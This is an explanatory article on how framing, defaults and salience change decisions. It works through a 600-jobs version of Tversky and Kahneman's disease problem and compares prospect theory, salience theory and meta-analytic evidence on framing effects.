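# Framing, Defaults and Salience: How Presentation Changes Decisions When the Content Stays the Same

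## What counts as changing the presentation and not the content

Framing, defaults and salience are three aspects of how a decision is presented. Framing is how the options are worded. For example, the same rescue plan can be described in terms of jobs saved or jobs lost. A default is the option that takes effect if the decision-maker does nothing. Salience is how much a payoff or attribute draws attention. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have gathered evidence that each can change what people choose even when the options stay the same. Governments have used some of these findings, for instance by enrolling employees in retirement savings plans unless they opt out.

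Suppose an organisation has 600 jobs at risk and its board must pick one of two plans. Plan A saves 200 jobs for certain. Plan B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. On average, both plans save 200 jobs. This is the disease problem that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) put to students in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, with jobs in place of lives.

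Whoever drafts the board paper can present the same two plans in different ways. The drafter can write that 400 jobs are lost under plan A, and that under plan B there is a one-third chance that no jobs are lost and a two-thirds chance that all 600 are. Each number of jobs lost is 600 minus the number saved in the original wording. The drafter can instead keep the "saved" wording and tick plan A in advance on the decision form, so that it goes ahead unless the board changes the tick. A third option is to keep the original wording, leave the form blank, and print "all 600" in large red type.

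### The basic terms

A frame is one of several descriptions of the same options and outcomes, so "200 jobs saved" and "400 jobs lost" are two frames for plan A. A framing effect is a difference in choice between groups that received different frames of the same problem. Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" differently, to mean the decision-maker's own conception of the problem, which depends partly on the wording and partly on the person's norms and habits. The political scientist Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, separates frames in communication, such as the wording of a text, from frames in thought, which are the reader's own understanding of the problem. An experimenter controls only the frame in communication, and a board member who reads "400 jobs lost" may well subtract and think about the 200 jobs saved.

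Studies of defaults usually compare opt-in, where plan A happens only if the board asks for it, with opt-out, where it happens unless the board objects. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, define the default effect as the difference in choice between these two conditions. In an active choice, no option is ticked in advance, and nothing happens until the board completes the form.

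In *Salience*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022) describe salience as the property that draws attention "bottom up", meaning automatically and regardless of the person's goals. They trace it to contrast with the surroundings, surprise relative to what the person remembers, and prominence. A red jacket among black tuxedos, for example, draws a guest's attention through contrast even if the guest is looking for a drink. On the board paper, the red type makes "all 600" prominent, and a figure far from what the board expected would be salient through surprise. People then give the salient item too much weight in the decision and the rest too little.

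The terms "frame", "default" and "salience" overlap. Bordalo and colleagues treat the choice between "lives saved" and "lives lost" as a case of salience, because each wording makes a different feature of the options prominent. The three terms therefore name things a drafter can change, and more than one of them may affect the reader through the same process. The whole arrangement of options, wording, order and defaults is called choice architecture.

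### Why theories of rational choice need description invariance

Description invariance is the principle that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman compare it to looking at two mountains from different places. Moving should not change which one looks taller.

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, shows why the principle matters. Let u(n) be the value the board places on n jobs surviving. Plan A is then worth u(200), and plan B is worth ⅓u(600) + ⅔u(0). A cautious board may value plan A more and a bold one plan B, and both are rational. But "400 jobs are lost" describes the same outcome as 200 jobs surviving, so its value is still u(200). No function u makes plan A better under one wording and plan B better under the other. A theorist could let u vary with the wording, but the theory could then no longer guide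 the board's choice, because the board has no stake in which wording the drafter picked.

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) ranks the principles behind expected utility by how hard they are to give up. Many theorists had already dropped cancellation, the rule that a chooser should ignore any circumstance in which all options yield the same outcome. Some had dropped transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C). Almost nobody was willing to drop dominance, the rule that an option that is better in one circumstance and no worse in any other should be chosen, and everybody accepted invariance. Tversky and Kahneman point out that invariance is so basic that theorists rarely state it as an axiom. They assume it when they write an option as a set of outcomes with probabilities.

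Breaking invariance can also cost money. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices side by side:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

Tversky and Kahneman asked people to consider two choices together: a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance to win $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance to lose $1,000. Most people, 73%, took the sure gain in the first choice and the gamble in the second, while only 3% chose the opposite pair. Added together, the popular pair gives a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The unpopular pair gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, so it has the same odds and each outcome is $10 better. When a separate group of 86 people saw the combined amounts, all of them chose the better pair. The respondents were mostly students answering hypothetical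 questions, though Tversky and Kahneman report a similar pattern in a version with real payoffs.

### Equivalent wording and different emphasis

Two different practices are called framing. Druckman calls one of them equivalency framing, in which the speaker swaps one phrase for a logically equivalent one, such as 5% unemployment for 95% employment. The switch from 200 saved to 400 lost is another example. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) also includes changes of scale. A firm that sheds 600 jobs a year sheds an average of 50 a month, and the smaller number may feel like a smaller problem.

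In emphasis framing, the speaker stresses some true considerations over others. One draft of the board paper might dwell on the cost of redundancy payments and another on what the closures would do to the town. Druckman's example is a Ku Klux Klan rally. People judge it differently depending on whether they think of it as a question of free speech or of public safety, and these two descriptions are not rewordings of each other.

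Description invariance applies only to equivalency framing. A board member who changes her mind after reading about the town has been reminded of a reason, and responding to a reason is not inconsistent. In a systematic review of political communication experiments, Brugman reports that about nine in ten of the frames were emphasis frames, so most of that work is not evidence that people violate invariance.

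Some cases fall between the two. In a classic American survey, 36% of respondents agreed that the United States should let in Communist newspaper reporters. The figure was 73% when interviewers asked the identical question after first asking whether a Communist country should let in American reporters. Druckman nonetheless places the result closer to emphasis framing, because the earlier question brings to mind a separate consideration, fairness. The red type on the board paper is a similar case. Both versions contain all the facts, but a hurried reader may notice different ones in each.

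### Where presentation ends

Changing the presentation is different from lying, from omitting evidence and from changing incentives, although it can shade into the last two.

A drafter who writes that plan A saves 300 jobs is lying. Reporting plan B's one-third chance of saving every job, but not what happens otherwise, is omission. The statement is true, but the board can't work out what plan B is worth, because the bad outcome might still save 300 jobs. Emphasis gradually becomes omission as an inconvenient figure moves from the first page to a footnote and then to an appendix that nobody reads. A sensible test is whether a reader could recover the same facts from either version in the time they actually have.

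Incentives change when the consequences of choosing change. If the directors receive a bonus for picking plan A, they face a different decision. A default can also change incentives if it takes a lot of work to reject. Changing a tick takes a second, which is negligible in a decision about 600 jobs. But if rejecting plan A requires a new forty-page business case, the drafter has made plan B harder to choose, and a shift towards plan A would be weak evidence about the effect of defaults themselves.

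True statements can still do harm. Bordalo and colleagues describe a salesman who truthfully tells a customer that a smartphone can break and then sells him overpriced insurance. Druckman surveys several standards that scholars have proposed for manipulation: that someone's preference rests on incorrect or biased information, that it differs from what the best available information would have produced, or that it leads the person to act against his or her own interests. By the last two standards, a speaker who says nothing false can still manipulate someone. Druckman concedes that these standards are hard to apply because they depend on knowing what the person would have chosen in other circumstances.

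Researchers have to test in each case whether two descriptions have the same content, because matching arithmetic is not enough. Many people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". If they also read "400 will die" as "at least 400", the two sentences no longer match, because the first allows for a better outcome and the second for a worse one. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) addressed this by rewriting the problem to be about a failing $600 investment, in which participants would keep "exactly one-third ($200)" or lose "exactly two-thirds ($400)".

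Everyday synonyms raise the same difficulty. In the mid-1970s, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. Druckman counts such results as equivalency framing only where the questions are clearly equivalent. Listeners can also reasonably infer things from a speaker's choice of one frame or default over another, which is called information leakage. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that a framing effect counts against someone's rationality only where no such inference is available.

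### How researchers measure the effects

The simplest measure is the percentage-point difference. If 58% of one group choose plan A under the "saved" wording and 42% of another group choose it under the "lost" wording, the effect is 16 points.

Studies with other kinds of outcome, such as the amount of money people donate, need a common scale, and the usual one is Cohen's d: the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. To connect d with percentages, imagine that each person has some inclination towards plan A, that these inclinations follow a bell curve, and that a person chooses plan A when the inclination passes a threshold. A change of presentation slides the whole curve along by d standard deviations. If the two groups lie evenly on either side of a 50–50 split, the shares choosing plan A are Φ(d/2) and Φ(−d/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve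 that lies below x. This gives:

| Cohen's d | Share choosing plan A in each group | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | about 58% against 42% | 16 points |
| 0.68 | about 63% against 37% | 27 points |

*Effect-Size Indices for Dichotomized Outcomes in Meta-Analysis* (Sánchez-Meca, Marín-Martínez and Chacón-Moscoso, 2003) used simulated data to compare seven ways of making such conversions. The method based on the bell curve was one of two that performed well.

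Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found an average default effect of 0.68. In the studies with a two-way choice, the average difference was 27.24 percentage points, very close to the figure in the table. The match is partly luck, because they calculated d with a different formula, the arcsine transformation, under which 0.68 around an even split would be about 67% against 33%. Their figure also measures the difference between two opposite defaults, and the difference between an active choice and a default may be smaller.

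The conversion holds only near an even split. If 5% of people would choose an option under one presentation, an effect of d = 0.68 raises that to about 17%, a gain of 12 points instead of 27.

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one version and the researcher compares groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees every version. This lets the researcher observe individuals switching, but participants can also notice the repetition and make their answers agree. Publication bias occurs when journals publish studies with positive results more often than studies without them, so the average across published studies tends to be too large.

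## Two formal theories: prospect theory and salience theory

Comparing two groups shows how large a framing effect is, but not what causes it. Two theories of the cause are precise enough to give numerical results for the 600-jobs problem. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the wording moves that point. In salience theory, people give too much weight to whatever stands out, and the wording changes what stands out. Both predict that the board picks plan A (200 jobs saved for certain) under the "saved" wording and plan B (a one-third chance of saving all 600) under the "lost" wording. Researchers chose the parameters of both theories to fit decisions about money, so the figures for jobs are only illustrative.

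### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, criticised expected utility as a description of how people choose and proposed a replacement. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, extended the theory to choices with any number of outcomes. They divide a choice into a framing phase, in which the person forms a picture of the options and outcomes, and a valuation phase, in which the person values each option as pictured and chooses the best.

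In the framing phase, a person adopts a reference point, the outcome against which they judge other outcomes as gains or losses. The "saved" wording suggests a reference point where all 600 jobs are gone, so 200 surviving jobs are a gain of 200. The "lost" wording suggests one where all 600 jobs are safe, so the same outcome is a loss of 400.

In the valuation phase, a value function turns each gain or loss into a number:

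- a gain of x is worth x^0.88
- a loss of x is worth −λ × x^0.88, where λ is greater than 1

Because the exponent is below 1, each extra job counts for less than the one before. Going from 0 to 100 jobs saved adds about 58 units of value, while going from 500 to 600 adds about 41. Tversky and Kahneman call this diminishing sensitivity. It encourages caution over gains and gambling over losses, since the last hundred jobs lost also hurt less than the first hundred. The multiplier λ represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than a gain of the same size.

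People also treat probabilities unevenly. Prospect theory replaces a probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The 1992 estimates of γ are 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. These values give small probabilities too much weight and moderate and large ones too little. A 1% chance of a gain is weighted as if it were about 5.5%. A one-third chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.336, which is almost unchanged, but a two-thirds chance of a loss gets only 0.564. When an option has several possible gains, the weight on each is w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing better). Plan B has only one nonzero outcome under either wording, so the weight on that outcome is w(p).

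| Wording | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| "Saved": value of the gain | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | 0.336 × 600^0.88 ≈ 0.336 × 278.5 ≈ 94 |
| "Lost": size of the loss, before loss aversion | 400^0.88 ≈ 195 | 0.564 × 600^0.88 ≈ 0.564 × 278.5 ≈ 157 |

The board chooses plan A under the "saved" wording because it is worth more, but switches to the gamble, plan B, under the "lost" wording because it is the smaller loss.

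Loss aversion does not affect this result. Every outcome under the "lost" wording is a loss or zero, so λ multiplies the values of both plans. If losses count double, the losses become 390 and 314, and plan B's is still smaller. Loss aversion affects a choice only when an option mixes gains with losses or the person compares a gain with a loss.

The reversal depends on the curve of the value function. If true probabilities replace the decision weights, plan B is worth 93 against the sure plan's 106 in gains, and its loss is 186 against 195, so the board still reverses its choice. If the decision weights stay but the value function is a straight line, plan B is worth 202 against 200 in gains and its loss is 338 against 400, so the board would gamble under both wordings. Decision weighting strengthens the effect in losses, where it accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 157 and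 195.

### Salience theory

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, explain the same reversal without a curved value function. For most of the paper, they assume that value is linear, so each job counts the same. The distortion comes entirely from the weights, which depend on how the options compare. Bordalo and colleagues call a person who chooses this way a "local thinker".

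The calculation starts with a list of states, meaning the different ways events could turn out. The jobs problem has two: plan B's gamble succeeds, with probability one-third, or it fails, with probability two-thirds. In each state, one option yields x and the other yields y. A common choice for the salience of the state is:

σ(x, y) = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ)

The numerator is the gap between the two payoffs, and the denominator grows with their size. The small constant θ stops every state that contains a zero from scoring exactly 1. Bordalo and colleagues do not insist on this formula, but they require any salience function to have three properties:

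- Ordering: a state becomes more salient when the range between its payoffs widens. A comparison of 600 with 200 stands out more than one of 500 with 300.
- Diminishing sensitivity: a state becomes less salient when the same amount is added to both of its positive payoffs. A comparison of 200 with 0 scores almost 1, and a comparison of 600 with 400 scores 0.2, although the gap is 200 each time.
- Reflection: turning gains into losses of the same size leaves the order of the states unchanged.

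The local thinker then ranks the states. The most salient gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. Each state's probability is multiplied by δ raised to the power of its rank, where δ lies between 0 and 1, and the results are rescaled so that they add up to 1. At δ = 1 the weights equal the true probabilities. As δ falls, the person concentrates more on the top-ranked state. With δ = 0.7 and θ = 0.1, the jobs problem works out as follows:

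| Wording and state | Plan A | Plan B | Salience | Probability × δ^rank | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved", gamble fails | 200 | 0 | 200/200.1 ≈ 1.00 | 2/3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.467 | 0.7407 |
| "Saved", gamble succeeds | 200 | 600 | 400/800.1 ≈ 0.50 | 1/3 × 0.49 ≈ 0.163 | 0.2593 |
| "Lost", gamble succeeds | −400 | 0 | 400/400.1 ≈ 1.00 | 1/3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.233 | 0.4167 |
| "Lost", gamble fails | −400 | −600 | 200/1,000.1 ≈ 0.20 | 2/3 × 0.49 ≈ 0.327 | 0.5833 |

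Under the "saved" wording, plan B is worth 0.2593 × 600, or about 156, compared with 200 for plan A. Under the "lost" wording, plan B is worth 0.5833 × −600, or −350, compared with −400 for plan A. The board again picks plan A under the first wording and plan B under the second.

Under both wordings, the plans differ by 400 jobs if the gamble succeeds and by 200 if it fails. If only the size of the difference mattered, success would always stand out more and the board would always gamble. But a comparison with zero also stands out, and the wording determines whether the zero occurs when the gamble fails (0 saved against 200 saved) or when it succeeds (0 lost against 400 lost). In prospect theory, diminishing sensitivity affects the value of the jobs themselves, whereas in salience theory it affects how strongly a comparison attracts attention.

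Any δ below 1 gives the same reversal, because the two plans have the same average and even a small distortion makes one look better than the other. The size of δ affects only the strength of the preference. Bordalo and colleagues picked 0.7 and 0.1 because these values fit their experiments with money gambles, and they say this is not a formal calibration.

The result is less certain if the value function is curved. Suppose each additional job lost hurts more than the last, perhaps because a town can absorb a few redundancies but not hundreds. The board then has a reason to accept the certain, moderate loss, which works against the salience of "0 lost". Bordalo and colleagues therefore call the exact mirror image between gains and losses a "knife-edge" property. They suggest that this curvature may explain why experimenters often find only a partial switch from caution in gains to gambling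 in losses.

Ranking the states also makes a plan's value jump suddenly. Suppose the board compares plan B, under the "saved" wording, with a different safe plan that saves only five jobs. The successful state is then slightly more salient, and plan B is worth 250. If the safe plan saves six jobs, the failed state becomes slightly more salient and plan B's value drops to 156. Such a large drop from a one-job change in the other plan is hard to believe. In the 2021 working-paper version of their review *Salience*, Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge Kontek's related criticism that these jumps leave some gambles with no certainty equivalent, meaning no sure amount that the person finds exactly as good. A smooth version of the weights avoids the problem, and the 2012 paper's main results still hold under it.

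### Extending salience to prices, memories and missing facts

Most purchases involve no gamble, so there are no states to rank. In *Salience and Consumer Choice*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013) apply the idea to a product's attributes, chiefly its price and quality. An attribute is salient when it differs by a large proportion from its average across the available options. The shopper gives the more salient attribute full weight and multiplies the other by δ, apart from a common scaling factor.

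The review illustrates this with toasters, and this version of the example uses round numbers. A basic toaster costs $20 and gives $40 worth of quality, and a better one costs $30 and gives $50 worth. A shopper who weighs price and quality equally is indifferent, since both leave a surplus of $20. But the prices differ proportionally more than the qualities do, so price is salient for both toasters. With δ = 0.7, the basic toaster is worth 0.7 × 40 − 20 = 8 and the better one 0.7 × 50 − 30 = 5, so the shopper buys the basic one.

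Now the shop adds a third toaster that costs $40 and gives $52 worth of quality. Nobody should want it, but it raises the average price to $30. The middle toaster's price is now average, so its quality stands out instead, and its value becomes 50 − 0.7 × 30 = 29. Price is salient for the other two toasters, so the basic one's value stays at 8 and the new one's is −3.6. The shopper switches to the middle toaster because of an option he or she never considered buying. Marketing researchers call such an option a decoy.

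The same model also applies to a framing effect in pricing. In an example from the statistician Savage, a buyer will pay $17,500 for a car with a radio instead of $17,000 for one without, but would not pay $500 for the radio after agreeing to buy the car. Bordalo and colleagues explain that $500 stands out as a separate price but is barely noticeable when added to $17,000, which is the same diminishing sensitivity as in the jobs example.

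*Memory, attention, and choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2020) adds the person's past experience to salience theory. An option brings similar experiences to mind, and their average forms a norm from which the person starts judging the option. Whatever departs from the norm attracts attention. The review gives the example of a shopper who remembers paying around $900 for laptops like the two on display. If the more expensive laptop is priced at $1,000, its price has a salience of 100/1,900, or about 0.05. At $1,200, the salience is 300/2,100, or about 0.14. The 2020 model uses salience itself as the weight, without any ranking, so each dollar of the price counts nearly three times as much at $1,200 as at $1,000. The shopper reacts to the extra $200 and also becomes more sensitive to price in general.

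What comes to mind depends on how often the person has met something, how similar it is to the present case, and how many other memories compete with it. An irrelevant reminder can therefore change the norm. In one of the review's examples, a diner is ready to pay $60 for a bottle of wine in a restaurant until someone mentions that a shop sells it for $30. Similarly, a loss of 400 jobs would startle the board after years of cutting about 50 a year, but less so after a year in which the organisation cut 300. The drafter could make the loss seem more or less startling by choosing which past year to mention.

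The review also accounts for facts that are out of view. It divides an option's attributes into those the decision-maker can see and those they must recall. Visible attributes always enter the valuation, but each hidden one enters only with some probability, because the visible ones interfere with recalling it. Bordalo and colleagues use this to explain the disease problem, on which the jobs problem is based. People reading about lives saved fail to think about lives lost, and vice versa. The zero in the description they read then attracts their attention, as in the calculation above.

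On this basis, Bordalo and colleagues claim to unify effects that economists usually explain separately. In their account, contrast between options explains probability weighting and menu effects such as the decoy effect. Surprise relative to memory explains reference points, and the prominence of some facts over others explains framing. The claim is attractive because it replaces several special assumptions with a single psychological tendency.

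The versions of salience theory differ more in their mathematics than in their psychology. The 2012 and 2013 models rank states or attributes and rescale the weights, and the 2020 model does neither. Their predictions also differ. In the review's adapted version, a surprisingly low price draws attention to price, so the shopper may decide not to buy a product that isn't worth much. The 2020 paper avoids this with a formula for products considered singly, which starts from each attribute's normal value and multiplies only the departure from that value by the attribute's salience. Bordalo and colleagues leave fully reconciling the 2013 and 2020 models to future work. The prominence account is also incomplete, because the review gives no rule for calculating how likely a reader of "200 saved" is to think of the 400 lost.

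### Attention and the kind of problem people think they face

A more recent paper by the same group, *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2026), tries to explain where the attention weights come from. It proposes that people first match the problem they face to a category of problems they have solved before, favouring categories that are familiar and similar to it. The category then determines what they attend to. Jam in a plain jar on a supermarket shelf looks like a "buying" problem, so shoppers concentrate on the price. The same jam in a fancy jar on a wooden board looks like a "consuming" problem, so they concentrate on the taste.

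The model gives each feature an attention weight between 0 and 1. A person who pays full attention to every feature follows expected utility. A person who pays less attention to an outcome treats it as closer to the average outcome. Paying less attention to the odds moves them towards equal chances, because the model raises each probability to the power of the attention weight and then rescales the results to sum to 1. A board member whose attention weight on the odds is 0.5 treats plan B's one-third chance as about 41%, and one who ignores the odds treats it as 50%.

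Inattention to the odds cannot produce the reversal by itself. At 41%, plan B saves about 249 jobs on average and loses about 351, so it beats plan A under both wordings. The wording must also change how much attention people give the best and worst outcomes. Bordalo and colleagues argue that a salient feature can do this by leading people to put the decision in a category where that feature is central, so they pay less attention to its other features. For example, a director might think of past redundancies when a board paper describes jobs lost, and of a successful rescue when it describes jobs saved.

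This would explain why two people can read the same page and respond differently. The 2012 model can account for the difference only by giving them different values of δ. Bordalo and colleagues point to earlier work on probability judgements that three of them carried out with Conlon and Kwon. Participants had to combine a base rate and a likelihood. Both their answers and their measured attention clustered around one or the other, rather than a blend of the two.

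This much freedom makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher who does not know which problems someone has faced before could attribute almost any choice to some category. Bordalo and colleagues suggest measuring people's experiences and the similarity of contexts separately from their choices. That would make the theory testable, but it requires far more information than researchers collect in a standard framing experiment.

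### Where the two theories predict different choices

Prospect theory and the 2012 salience model both predict the reversal in the jobs problem, so an experiment that only reproduces it cannot distinguish between them. In prospect theory, each option is valued on its own once the reference point is set, whereas in salience theory an option's value depends on how it compares with the others.

One difference concerns outcomes that depend on the same event. The economist Allais devised a famous pair of choices, which Kahneman and Tversky adapted. In the version below, a single draw decides what both lotteries pay, and z is an amount that they share:

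| Probability | Lottery 1 pays | Lottery 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0 | $2,400 |
| 33% | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| 66% | z | z |

Both lotteries pay z with a 66% chance. If z is $2,400, lottery 2 pays $2,400 for certain. If z is zero, lottery 2 gives a 34% chance of $2,400 and lottery 1 a 33% chance of $2,500. When experimenters describe each lottery separately, without the table, most people choose lottery 2 in the first case and lottery 1 in the second. Expected utility theory rules out this switch, because z is the same for both lotteries and should not affect the choice between them.

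Prospect theory explains the switch with decision weights. A drop from certainty to 99% feels much larger than a drop from 34% to 33%. With the 1992 parameters, lottery 2 scores 943 and lottery 1 scores 871 when z is $2,400. When z is zero, lottery 1 scores 327 and lottery 2 scores 320. These scores don't depend on whether one draw settles both lotteries. The table leaves each lottery's odds unchanged, so the theory predicts the same switch there too.

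In salience theory, the switch happens only if the two lotteries are drawn separately. When they are and z is zero, lottery 1 can pay $2,500 while lottery 2 pays nothing, and this state attracts the most attention. With a single draw, that state cannot happen. The payoffs in the bottom row of the table are identical, so that row has no salience and cancels out, which leaves the same comparison whatever z is. With δ = 0.7, the 1% chance of missing out on $2,400 counts for 24 against lottery 1, and the 33% chance of an extra $100 counts for 0.7 × 33 = 23.1 in its favour. The local thinker therefore narrowly prefers lottery 2 for both values of z.

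So a drafter who sets out two projects scenario by scenario, instead of describing each one separately, could change the board's choice according to salience theory but not according to prospect theory's formulas. Experimenters have tested this prediction with lotteries. A failure to switch would not refute everything Kahneman and Tversky proposed, because they suggested informally that people edit out whatever two options have in common before valuing them, which would also remove the bottom row. Bordalo and colleagues point out that this editing is not part of the formal model.

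The theories also differ in how they treat an added option. In prospect theory, a third toaster does not change the values of the other two if the reference point is fixed. A prospect theorist can explain the decoy's effect by assuming that the new toaster changes the reference point, and the review notes that the traditional explanations work in roughly this way. Salience theory does not require this assumption, because adding the third toaster changes the average price. It also predicts, more specifically, that a decoy can make the better of two products more attractive but not the cheaper, lower-quality one.

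The theories also disagree about options that people consider one at a time. Suppose plan C has a 90% chance of saving 300 jobs and plan D has an independent 45% chance of saving all 600, so that both save 270 on average. A board that sees each plan alone compares it with saving nobody, and success is what stands out. With δ = 0.7, plan C is then worth about 278 and plan D about 323. A board that sees them together notices that plan D often saves nobody when plan C saves 300:

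- Plan D succeeds and plan C fails: 4.5% × 600 = 27 in favour of D.
- Plan C succeeds and plan D fails: 49.5% × 300 × 0.7 ≈ 104 in favour of C.
- Both succeed: 40.5% × 300 × 0.49 ≈ 60 in favour of D.

Plan C comes out ahead by about 17. The board would therefore value plan D more highly when each plan has its own paper, but choose plan C when one paper presents both. Prospect theory gives each plan a single value, so the order stays the same. Psychologists have known of a similar pattern, called preference reversal, since the 1970s. People choose the safer of two lotteries but ask a higher price for the riskier one.

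### What neither theory explains

Both calculations assume that the board takes its reference point from the wording, but neither formula implies this. The organisation employs all 600 people today, so a board that judged the plans from the present situation would see losses under both wordings and choose plan B each time. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge in the 1992 paper that "no formal theory of framing is available" and apply their mathematics only after the framing phase. The 2012 salience model likewise takes the gains or losses as the wording gives them. The prominence account proposes that people adopt the wording's reference point because they fail to recall the other description, but it has no formula for when they fail.

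The formulas also leave out several things a drafter can do. The 2012 paper mentions past experience, details of presentation and the colour of the font as possible sources of salience, but does not model them. The large red "all 600" on the board paper therefore changes nothing in the calculation. The idea of prominence covers it in principle, but someone would have to measure how much attention red type attracts. Emphasis framing is harder still to include, because a paragraph about what the closures would do to the town adds a consideration that was not among the payoffs. A theorist would have to decide how to value it before either theory could predict its effect.

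Neither theory allows for information leakage, such as a hint in the word "saved" that the drafter favours plan A. Psychologists have also proposed other explanations for the reversal. These include fuzzy-trace theory, in which people reduce the numbers to "some saved" against "perhaps none", and query theory, in which the order of people's thoughts affects their choice.

Defaults fit these theories less well than wording does. Researchers usually apply prospect theory to defaults by assuming that the pre-ticked option becomes the reference point. If the drafter ticks plan A, switching to plan B means a one-third chance of gaining 400 jobs and a two-thirds chance of losing 200. Before loss aversion, the gain is worth 0.336 × 400^0.88, or about 65, and the loss is worth 0.564 × 200^0.88, or about 60, so the board would switch. If losses count double, the loss rises to about 119 and the board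 stays with plan A. Loss aversion therefore determines the choice here, although it made no difference to the effect of wording.

But this explanation depends entirely on the assumption about the reference point, which is not part of prospect theory. The assumption also doesn't fit the 1992 model if the drafter ticks plan B, because the reference point would then be a gamble, and the model measures gains and losses from a single fixed outcome. Economists, notably Kőszegi and Rabin, have built further theories of how reference points form. Salience theory could treat the tick as making plan A more prominent. It would then predict more attention to plan A but not necessarily more support for it, since people may also notice its faults.

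Both theories describe someone who compares options and picks one, but a default takes effect when nobody does this. A director might leave the default plan ticked because the meeting is running late or because changing it takes effort. That director has not valued the plans, so no value of λ or δ can represent what happened.

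## Experiments on gain and loss wording

In an experiment published in 1981, most people chose an option with a certain outcome when they read about lives saved, and a gamble when they read about lives lost. Prospect theory and salience theory can both account for this result. Researchers have since repeated the experiment many times. The effect is real, but roughly half as large as the original figures suggest.

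### The 1981 disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman gave short questionnaires to students in classrooms at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. Students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read the programmes' outcomes described as people saved, and a separate group of 155 read them described as deaths.

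| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | 200 people saved: 72% chose this | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is: 28% |
| "Die" | 400 people die: 22% chose this | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 do: 78% |

The certain option was therefore 50 percentage points more popular under the "saved" wording, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Each student saw only one version, but if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have answered the other version differently. Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal in several other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

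The students had to pick one of the programmes, even if they had no preference. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) notes that most later experiments have the same restriction. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so some students may have been close to indifferent, and a small effect of the wording would have been enough to decide their choice. The 50 points measure how many people the wording moved, but not how strongly they felt about their choice.

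The students also knew that no lives depended on their answers. Another experiment in the 1981 paper comes closer to a real decision, because Tversky and Kahneman told participants that one in ten of them would play for money. A group of 85 read about a two-stage game that had a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with no prize. Before the game began, they had to choose whether they would get $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45 if they reached the second stage. Of this group, 74% chose the $30. Another group of 81 chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. These are the overall odds of the same two gambles, but only 42% chose the $30.

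Tversky and Kahneman call this the pseudocertainty effect, because the first group treated the $30 as certain although they would probably never reach the second stage. The experiment varied the description of the odds but not the wording of gains and losses, so it does not confirm the disease result. It shows that a framing effect can still occur when people have a chance of being paid.

### Three kinds of gain and loss wording

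The disease problem is only one way to contrast positive and negative descriptions. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) divided framing into risky-choice, attribute and goal framing.

In risky-choice framing, people choose between options that differ in risk, and the wording presents the outcomes as gains or losses. The disease problem is the standard example.

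Attribute framing changes the description of one feature of something. A shop can label the same minced beef as 80% lean or 20% fat, and people tend to rate it more highly under the first label. Rating the beef involves no gamble, so attitudes to risk can't explain the difference. Most researchers think the positive label brings positive associations to mind.

In goal framing, a writer encourages an action by describing either the benefit of taking it or the disadvantage of not taking it. In a health leaflet, the writer could explain that people who attend screening are more likely to catch a cancer early, or that people who miss it are less likely to. Both versions recommend screening, and the researcher measures which persuades more people.

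The board paper in the 600-jobs example could use all three. It could count jobs saved or jobs lost, describe a retraining scheme as having a 70% success rate or a 30% failure rate, and argue for a quick decision by stating what the board gains by acting or loses by waiting.

The evidence is stronger for some types of framing than for others. Piñon and Gambara, in *A meta-analytic review of framming effect*, pooled 51 studies published between 1997 and 2003, with nearly 13,500 participants. They found an average Cohen's d of 0.44 for risky-choice framing, 0.26 for attribute framing and 0.44 for goal framing. The goal framing figure now looks too high, because Kühberger cites four later meta-analyses that found very small and mostly non-significant effects. He doubts that the effect exists. He considers attribute framing reliable, but notes recent evidence that it shrinks or disappears once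 people have tried the product, so a label probably matters most when people have little other information.

### How large the effect is

Kühberger published the first large meta-analysis of risky-choice framing, *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions*, in 1998. He combined 230 effect sizes from 136 papers and found a small to moderate average effect, which publication bias may have inflated.

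Steiger and Kühberger (2018) therefore reanalysed the same data with a method called p-curve, which uses only the statistically significant results. If an effect is real, most of those results should have p-values well below the usual 5% threshold. Researchers can estimate the size of the effect from the shape of the distribution without knowing how many studies went unpublished. According to Kühberger's 2023 review, the effect varied in size between types of experiment but did not disappear.

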